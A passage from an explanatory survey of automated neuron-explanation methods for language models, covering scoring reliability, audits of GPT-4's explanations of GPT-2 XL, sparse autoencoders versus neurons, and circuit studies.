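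Simulation is still used despite its cost. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, calls it the most common way to score descriptions automatically. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the procedure to sparse autoencoder features, using the company's model, Claude, instead of GPT-4. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, also has labels in the original format, written by GPT-4o mini. For instance, one feature of Llama-3.1-8B is labelled "instances of the word 'description' or its variations". Vision researchers have also adapted the procedure. *LINE* (2026) describes a version in which SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, uses a neuron's description to predict its activations on thousands of photographs.

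### How much a single score can vary

The same explanation can get different scores on different test passages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured this for sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value near 1 means that features keep their scores when the conditions change.

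The intraclass correlation for simulation scores was 0.86 in Pythia and 0.93 in Apertus when only the explanations were paraphrased. With a new random set of activating examples, it was −0.02 and −0.05, so a feature's rank among the others was essentially a matter of chance. Detection was the most stable test overall, but a new draw of examples reduced its correlation to 0.18 and 0.07.

The average over hundreds of features was much steadier, so we can reasonably say that most neurons in GPT-2 XL scored poorly, but we have less reason to single out one neuron because it scored 0.8 on ten excerpts. GPT-2 XL's scores may be somewhat more stable than those van der Ben and colleagues measured, since they did not test that model and their passages were only 32 tokens long.

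### Models trained to describe neurons

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 without further training. Choi and colleagues, at the interpretability organisation Transluce, trained models for each role and used them to describe all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neurons in this model can have strongly negative activations as well as positive ones, so they gave each neuron two descriptions, one for each sign.

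Their main improvement was generating many candidate descriptions and keeping the best. For one neuron, five candidates scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The worst was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", while the best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". The average score of the best candidate rose with the number of candidates, but with diminishing returns.

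Testing so many candidates requires a cheap simulator, so they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict activations directly. They then trained GPT-4o mini on the best descriptions, which improved its first attempts. For the final database, this model wrote 25 candidates for each description. The whole project cost about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron.

On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. In 2023, by contrast, people did better than GPT-4. But the expert, one of the researchers, wrote about three descriptions per neuron, while the model wrote 25. The simulator was also trained on machine-written descriptions and might favour them. With an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the simulator, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's.

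The increase from 0.151 to 0.61 is not a fair measure of progress either, because Choi and colleagues studied a different model and tested with 20 strongly activating excerpts for every five random ones, while Bills and colleagues used equal numbers. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator may learn links between descriptions and activations that mean nothing to a human reader, which would raise the scores without making the descriptions clearer.

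*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) raises the possibility that a model may be the best explainer of its own internals. After similar training, models explained their own internals better than other models could, even when the other models were more capable.

### Describing effects

Some features can be explained only by their effect on the model's output. EleutherAI describes a feature in a Pythia model that fires on various function words and punctuation marks. The passages that activate it most have nothing obvious in common, but the feature raises the probability of "her", "she" and "herself". The correct explanation, that it promotes female pronouns, would fail a simulation test because it does not predict where the feature fires.

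In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced intervention scoring, which tests whether an explanation fits the effects of changing a feature. With it, they found explanations for features that the other scores had missed. *ADAG* (2026) explains a neuron's activations and its effects separately. One explainer is given passages that activate the neuron, and another is given possible next tokens, each with a number from −10 to 10 for how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses it.

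### Agents that test their own descriptions

An explainer that sees only a fixed set of passages cannot check its guesses. A simple remedy is to write new text that fits the explanation and see whether the neuron fires. When EleutherAI tried this with GPT-2 features, for many explanations the new text did not activate the feature, either because the explanation left out necessary context or because the model writing the text was not good enough.

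MAIA, an agent based on a version of GPT-4 that can process images, makes such tests part of the search. Atkinson and Feucht describe how it can investigate a neuron in a vision model by looking up the images that activate the neuron most, generating new ones, editing them, and using the results to plan its next experiment. For artificial neurons whose correct descriptions were known, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by people.

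*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses several agents to describe language-model neurons that fire on unrelated things. One agent writes broad descriptions, another splits them into single conditions, and a third groups conditions with similar meanings. A final agent, given the scores of earlier versions, rewrites each group's description in up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round.

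In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, the rewriting raised the average score from 0.453 to 0.508. Across four layers in each of three models, the gains were about 0.05 to 0.10. The comparison is only with a version of the system that does no rewriting, and it covers only the neurons that fired most often in each layer. The system also found about five meanings per neuron in Llama, but this may be an overestimate. Of the six final descriptions for one neuron, three concern the "#" symbol or the start of a comment in code, which could easily be the same meaning.

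## Testing whether neuron explanations are true

An explanation's score is based on about ten excerpts, and researchers often choose half of them because the neuron fires strongly there, so the explanation may not hold for other text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* was the first independent audit of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. Jing Huang and colleagues tested whether each neuron fires only on the text its explanation describes, and on all of it, and whether the model uses the neuron to handle the concept in the explanation.

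### Precision and recall

Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 with an explanation score of at least 0.8, so they tested only GPT-4's highest-scoring explanations. They treated each explanation as a set of words and phrases. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000", "2001", "the year before 2002" and so on. An explanation is correct if the neuron's activation is above zero on everything in the set and on nothing else.

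GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and wrote a sentence around each one. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the explanation. They then computed two measures:

precision = fitting strings on which the neuron fires / all fitting strings

recall = fitting strings on which the neuron fires / all strings on which the neuron fires

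Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. A typical neuron did not activate on about a third of the text its explanation described, and the explanation missed half of the text that did activate it. The F1 score, which combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's explanations do contain information about the neurons they describe.

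Among these 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and the original explanation score was −0.1. All the original scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range this narrow would weaken any correlation. Still, a researcher who picks a neuron that scored 0.95 over one that scored 0.85 should not expect a more accurate explanation.

Some of the errors suggest what the neurons were responding to. One neuron that GPT-4 had explained as "days of the week" fired on them only when they followed the word "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another, explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", fired about as strongly on "major" and "enormous". The researchers found this problem with antonyms in at least six of the 100 explanations they inspected by hand. More often, the neuron also fired on a second, unrelated concept, as a polysemantic neuron would.

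The test is strict in counting any activation above zero as firing. An explanation that correctly describes a neuron's strong responses loses recall for every weak response it leaves out.

### Why a false explanation can score well

As the "don't stop" example showed, a few random excerpts will seldom include the text needed to show that an explanation is too broad. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation gets a nearly perfect score, although half of it is false. In a precision test, half of the sentences would contain "2001" and the neuron would not fire on them, so precision would be 0.5.

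If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the scorer needs about 3,000 random excerpts for a 95% chance of including one, so adding a few more would not solve the problem. Writing sentences that contain "2001", as Huang and colleagues did, is much more efficient.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, extend this argument to 18 ways of scoring explanations. In one of their examples, a neuron in a vision model fires on pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

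| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Overlap here is the Jaccard index between the images that fit the explanation and those that activate the neuron. For a neuron that responds to pets, "pet" and "animal" get the same recall, and "pet" and "dog" get the same precision, so only overlap is highest for the right explanation, "pet".

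They tested which scores catch explanations that are too broad by taking the correct labels for a neuron and adding an equal number of false ones at random. This should lower a useful score. Ordinary correlation fell for 99.9% of the real neurons, but correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs fell for only 60%. For simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly, the figures were 100% and 44%. Bills and colleagues used the same mixture of inputs for their top-and-random score. It contains so many strongly activating inputs that the score behaves much like recall.

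Tests can also fail to show that an explanation is too narrow. Zhang and Wang, in their work on evaluating sparse autoencoders, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles, about one token in 10,000. A random test set may contain neither. Predictions based on an explanation that mentions only Socrates would then all be correct, because the feature never fires on the test set.

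Their alternative gives a language model the explanation and three passages, one each from the feature's low, middle and high activations. The model has to rank the passages by activation, which it would do correctly by chance one time in six. They checked the method on 80 artificial features by comparing the correct explanation with one that swapped the high and middle activations. The correct explanation scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 features, but for at most 22 on tests that check only whether the feature fires.

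Zhang and Wang then applied the ranking test to more than 600 sparse autoencoders. They divided each autoencoder's features into quarters by each feature's average share of the total activation. The language model ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the top quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and two of the seven autoencoder types did not clearly show it. But the top quarter has the most influence on any analysis that uses these features, and an average over all features gives it no extra weight.

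### Swapping activations between prompts

A neuron can fire on years without helping the model reason about them. Huang and colleagues tested for this with activation patching. In their example, a model should continue "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If the model relies on the neuron for the year, replacing the neuron's activation with its activation from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001".

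Individual neurons rarely have this much influence, so they tested groups. They collected explanations that mention a common concept, such as numbers, verbs, locations or people's names. For each concept they wrote two tasks that GPT-2 XL could do perfectly. "The capital of Canada is", for example, tests locations, and "The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (" tests numbers, because the model has to convert the distance to kilometres. They ranked the neurons in three ways and swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to all of them:

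- by the score of a GPT-4 explanation that names the concept
- by how strongly the neuron fires on the relevant tokens and how weakly on the others
- at random

On most tasks, swapping the neurons chosen with GPT-4's explanations changed the answer about as often as swapping random ones. For numbers, it changed the answer more often than swapping random neurons, but much less often than swapping neurons chosen by their activations on the relevant tokens. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by activation on those tokens accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The researchers found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the answer.

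The explanations hardly beat the random baseline, so anyone who used them to decide which neurons to edit would do about as well by picking neurons at random. The token-based ranking has an advantage that the random baseline lacks, because it uses activations from the test prompts themselves. Bills and colleagues had also warned that their explanations do not cover a neuron's effects.

### Explanations too vague to refute

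More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to", and many others are just as vague. One is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which can't be tested with the word "mozzarella". The explanation fits whether or not the neuron fires, because mozzarella is a related food but isn't pizza.

The word "specifically" causes a similar problem. It is unclear whether the explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" predicts that the neuron fires on question marks, and someone reading it in a database of finished explanations cannot ask which was meant. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their tests, so their error rates do not include this problem.

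They suggest writing explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language, so that every prediction is definite. This works well for a neuron that activates on words ending in "amy". It is much harder to see how a short program could express "similes", and readers would lose the convenience of ordinary language. A more modest solution is to require each explanation to include examples of text on which the neuron should not activate.

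### How the test set affects the score

The score also depends on how researchers build the test. Van der Ben and colleagues separated the sources of variation in scores for sparse autoencoder features. In Pythia-160M, the random choice of activating examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%.

They also found that scores changed when the test text came from a different source. Some of this change is legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score badly on Wikipedia. But scores also changed between two collections of general web text, which specialisation is unlikely to explain.

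In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asked how high a score is possible without using the explanation. On 400 of the original GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160 on average. OpenAI's files list the five top-activating excerpts first, and a rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five and 0 everywhere else scores 0.227. GPT-4 did not know the order, so it could not have used this rule. But the result shows how much of the score depends on knowing which excerpts activate the neuron, rather than which words within them do.

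The fuzzing test, in which a model judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation, has a cruder flaw, since the number of marks can give away the answer. In Neuronpedia's stored tests for GPT-2 small, passages the model should reject had 3.6 marks on average, and those it should accept had 1.9. A rule that is given the number of marks in the passages to reject, and rejects any passage with that number, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two groups. The language models that read the explanations were right 83.8% of the time.

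However, the models do not seem to have been counting marks. When Chen removed the difference, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. In another control, Chen gave the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons to Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers. Its predictions scored 0.197 with the right explanations and 0.017 with shuffled ones. The explanations therefore help predict activations, but a score means little unless researchers also report the score of a rule that ignores the explanation. Chen did not find that published rankings of features were wrong.

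### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

A stronger control is to run the whole procedure on a network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and in another they used the weights from before training. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version, had Llama-3.1-70B explain 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the explanations with fuzzing and detection.

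In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so repeated words had different inputs, and scores fell almost to chance. This drop also makes it unlikely that the scoring model was relying on the pattern of marks, since that pattern would still have been present.

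The likely reason is that a random network still treats the same word similarly each time. One feature from an untrained network fired on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical equipment or running shoes. Its explanation began "Nouns denoting people who train others", although the feature responded to the token regardless of its meaning. In the trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, while features in the random models still fired on only one or a few.

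Explanations of trained models may still be true despite these results. A feature in a random network can fire on "papers", and an explanation that describes this is correct. Researchers go wrong when they treat a high average score as evidence that a method has found something the model learned. The difference between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest models, so the scores can sometimes reflect training. Researchers still use such scores to argue that neurons are legible. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, reports an average of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with equal loss. Scoring untrained versions of both models would show how much of that difference comes from training.

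### Explanations as hypotheses

One reply is that people should treat an automatic explanation as an easily produced first guess to test, not as a finding. Huang and colleagues accept that the explanations can be useful for this. A guess with a precision of 0.64 is a much better starting point than none, especially when a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it requires a lot of work from the person using it. They have to make the explanation specific enough to be proved wrong, test it on text that might contradict it, and patch the neuron before claiming that it affects anything. For most neurons, nobody will do this, so an untested label that someone looks up while studying a circuit can easily become part of the conclusion.

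The guesses may also focus on the wrong part of a neuron's behaviour. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, ablated each neuron in an image classifier and measured how much the classifier's predictions changed on 50,000 images. The 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only about 1.5% of its total effect. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations but to dog-like animals at lower ones, which the top images would not reveal. Language models may differ, but Bills and colleagues also showed GPT-4 only the excerpts with the highest activations.

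### Describing what a neuron does to the output

If explanations miss a neuron's effects, researchers can describe those effects directly. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on text about business and competition and promotes words related to war. Together, the descriptions of its inputs and effects suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

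VocabProj and TokenChange are two methods for finding a feature's effects on the model's output. VocabProj applies the unembedding matrix to the vector that the feature adds to the model, and lists the tokens whose scores rise or fall most. This takes a single matrix multiplication and no input text. TokenChange forces the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' logits change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a description.

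To test a description, they amplified the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think". They did the same with two random features, and a language model had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description. Descriptions based on effects usually did better on this test, sometimes by 15 to 30 percentage points, while those based on activating text were better for predicting what makes the feature fire. Descriptions that combined all the information generally did best on both tests.

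The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features of Gemma-2 2B, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the remaining 46%, the description of effects added a different aspect or named a broader concept. *Circuit Insights* (2025) combines both kinds in a single description of what triggers a feature and what the feature then does.

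Comparing features' effects on the model's output can also show that two features are less distinct than descriptions of when they fire would suggest. Zhang and Wang found one feature in Pythia-160M that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose". Adding either one's output vector to the model raised the logit of the same token, "aim", by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61).

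Output-based descriptions work only for effects that the model's vocabulary can express, so a feature that tracks a token's position may produce a meaningless list. Amplifying a feature at every token also pushes the model outside its normal range, where the feature may behave differently. The method was weakest for MLP layers, which contain the neurons that Bills and colleagues tried to explain. The best descriptions of MLP features passed the output test only 45–50% of the time, compared with about 66% for residual stream features and 33% for guessing.

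## Whether single neurons are the right unit to explain

Most of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons predicted activations poorly. A better explainer would help, but many researchers suspected that most neurons have no short, accurate description because the concepts a model uses don't correspond to individual neurons. Much of the field therefore turned to SAE features. In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon, including Nick Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's neuron explanation project and co-written its results with Bills.

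### The case against neurons

The most famous polysemantic neuron belongs to an image model and fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed at least as confusing. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* cites two results from 2023. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic graded neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In a project at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

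Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe further objections in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron's explanation can change with the dataset, because researchers usually start from the excerpts on which the neuron fires most strongly, and these differ between datasets. A neuron that seems to respond to place names in news articles might seem to respond to something else in computer code. Models also appear to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, which makes it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Finally, facts seem to be spread over many neurons, since researchers usually have to change a lot of them before the model gets a fact wrong.

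Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, since overlapping directions cost a network little when the concepts rarely occur together.

But a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. The simplest is a rotation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts, one as the activations (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). The first neuron fires on both concepts, even though the layer has as many neurons as concepts and the concepts' directions are at right angles. A network could also represent concepts nonlinearly, or build representations from parts without a separate direction for each concept. A neuron that fires on unrelated things is therefore only weak evidence of superposition.

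### What sparse autoencoders cost

If concepts correspond to directions rather than neurons, an SAE is a natural way to look for them. *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, described SAEs as the most successful tools of their kind so far. Cammarata and his colleagues, also at Goodfire, later made the case for neurons.

An SAE only approximates the activations it rewrites. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model's residual stream usually made the model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Studying circuits requires SAEs in several layers at once, which may do more damage. Bushnaq also pointed out that the usual way of reporting the loss hides how large the damage is, because an increase from 1.5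 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda replied that converting a loss into compute is difficult, so the estimate is rough.

The features also depend on how researchers train the SAE. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as two directions at right angles, and both have strength 1 on the word "dog". An SAE with one feature for each direction incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the "dog" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same vector by itself with strength √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "dog" feature that includes "animal", and the "animal" feature stops firing on dogs. Researchers call this absorption. In a related problem, splitting, a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones. The list of features therefore partly reflects the penalty and the dictionary size,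 so two researchers can get different lists from the same model.

*Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* explains why it is hard to trace a circuit from one SAE feature to another through an MLP layer. A feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the whole layer with a wider one in which few units fire at a time, but the replacement only approximates the original layer.

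Another approach is to change the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers in which each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. This approach does not help explain existing models.

### Circuits built from neurons

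If neurons were the wrong unit, circuits made of neurons should be much larger than circuits made of SAE features. Transluce's *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested this on Llama-3.1-8B.

Earlier studies compared SAE features with the coordinates of an MLP layer's output vector, each of which is a sum over all the neurons in the layer. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately before this sum, which encourages concepts to line up with neurons but not with output coordinates. When the Transluce researchers used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

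The task was subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The parents", which should be followed by "are", and "The secretaries near the cars", by "have". For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs of prompts to choose the neurons and 40 other pairs to test them. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE circuits. RelP, the attribution method that later did well on MIB, eliminated this difference. It freezes each gate, attention weight and rescaling factor at its value from the real run, which makes the rest of the computation linear. Like EAP, it then multiplies each neuron's change in activation by the gradient. This takes one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this study.

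About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb when the researchers fixed all other neurons at their average activations. Ablating the 200 instead removed almost all of that preference. The 200 are a small fraction of the model's 458,752 neurons, but they are not a complete mechanism. The test ablated only MLP neurons, so the attention heads that carry information from the subject to the verb were still working. The connections were also far less sparse than the neurons. Reaching 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 edges, which is too many for a person to read.

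The researchers then combined circuit discovery with the neuron descriptions that Choi and colleagues had produced for the Instruct version of the model. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. RelP selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital, and saying "Austin". Anthropic researchers had found the same six categories in a different model, using a type of transcoder.

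To check the labels, they multiplied the activations in each group by a constant. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the label. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. One neuron, whose description was the word "is" when referring to state capitals, had an especially large effect. Setting its strength between zero and twice the normal value switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. By contrast, Jing Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

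Transluce's work is the best evidence so far that neuron descriptions can help explain a circuit. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons, only 9% of those RelP selected, because their descriptions made sense. The experiment shows that these neurons can change the answer, but it doesn't show that they are enough to produce it.

### Rereading the classic evidence

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues more broadly that researchers, including himself, misread the evidence that had persuaded them neurons were the wrong unit to explain. He calls this a working hypothesis.

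In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that received close attention in the field's early years. They found that a car neuron seemed to feed into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and concluded that the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car from that combination. This was the only such circuit they published, and he knows of no other example.

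InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons, which Cammarata blames on the architecture and weak tools. When he retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, he judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest ones covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has several for different kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons, since the smallest versions would then have the most confusing neurons.

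Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic neurons in language models to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends to things related to what it already detects. One neuron started with the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it polysemantic, and a short description would still fit it badly. Cammarata disputes only that the combination is arbitrary. But a chain of small steps can link almost any two concepts after the fact, so his account is convincing only for neurons that someone has followed through training, as Cammarata says he has begun to do.

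He also gives rough estimates for the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range. About 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic fires weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. The 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, which came from a different model and measured how well GPT-4's explanations predicted activations.

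### How sparse and predictable neurons are

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, November 2026) reported more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP layer into many small networks, called experts, and uses a router to choose a few of them for each token. A dense model uses the whole layer for every token.

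*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token, which kept 320 of 4,096 neurons, raised the loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct next token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. Bushnaq's warning about SAEs applies here too, since a small rise in a low loss can equal the improvement from a lot of training.

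This result shows that most activations matter little at any one moment, but it doesn't show that each important neuron has only one meaning. Superposition works best when concepts are rare, and neurons that represent several rare concepts would also be inactive most of the time.

To find out what the neurons do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output. They grouped these small circuits into modes, so two texts with nothing obvious in common can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some were truly polysemantic, and an appendix describes a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode.

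AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A model used the description to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model used it to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the network repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
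- A model used it to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the least informative of these results, because random passages rarely show that a description is too broad. The simulation test is harder to pass, but it covers only strong activations, which the researchers also found easiest to describe.

### From what makes a neuron fire to what it adds

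Shone and Dunlap, who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied polysemantic neurons by looking at what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. They point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a companion post on safety uses, that a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so the prompt can change only the sign and size of what it adds.

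Their main example is neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", although anyone who compared the two texts would probably call it polysemantic. The automatic description from Choi and colleagues covers only when the neuron fires and does not mention "John".

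The sign matters here. A neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums of its input, after passing one of them, the gate, through a function called SiLU:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)).

If g is 3 and u is −2, the activation is 2.86 × −2 = −5.7. If g is −3, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only −0.14 × −2 = 0.28. The "John" neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so its contribution points along −w, and a researcher who decoded w would be reading the wrong direction.

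Shone and Dunlap translated these vectors into tokens with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which estimates how a change at one layer affects the model's later processing, averaged over many positions in text. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the vectors kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. They also confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact spread over many neurons can still be readable.

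The 1% figure depends partly on what counts as one meaning. The "John" neuron adds a single token, but that token stands for two unrelated people, so the neuron could be counted as having one meaning or two. The readings also depend on the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some text positions contribute very noisy gradients to the lens's average, and built an improved version that discards most of the poor readings.

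### Larger models and unusual text

Goodfire's sparsity figure came from one model, so inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixture-of-experts, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed loss to rise by up to 2.9% and looked for the smallest share of neurons each model could keep per token within that limit.

In all four dense families the share fell as models grew. In Gemma 3, for example, it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew much faster, so the number needed for each token went up:

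| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are far larger than the 200 neurons in Transluce's circuit for verb agreement, but they count the neurons a model needs for all its predictions on ordinary text, while a circuit covers one behaviour. Researchers who study one behaviour at a time may never have to deal with 286,000 neurons, but anyone who wants to account for everything a large model does on a single token would.

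The low share in Goodfire's model also depends partly on what the researchers counted. Each layer has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With the shared expert's neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the same loss limit.

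The router may make neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert receives only the tokens the router sends it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They had not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. The study also does not test how many meanings each neuron has. At the end of November 2026, inneratom-ai announced a separate labelling study to check Cammarata's 90% estimate.

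The old objection that explanations change with the dataset still applies. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the value of Goodfire's results depends on the text they are based on, because people want interpretability most for behaviour that nobody expected. The post proposes tests on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, random words, tokens that trigger strange behaviour, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It offers no measurements of its own, so it does not show that neuron descriptions fail on such text. But it suggests a useful minimum standard, that an explanation should help a researcher predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

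## How a small transformer adds numbers with rotations

Nobody has a full account of what Llama or Qwen computes, so researchers who explain a single neuron in these models cannot check their explanation against an account of the whole network. Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem by training a transformer on a task so simple that they could explain the network from input to output.

The task is addition modulo 113, so 50 + 80 = 130 becomes 17, the remainder after division by 113. The input is three tokens, two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and at the equals sign it produces a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. The tokens have no numerical meaning at first, so the network has to learn from examples that 51 comes after 50.

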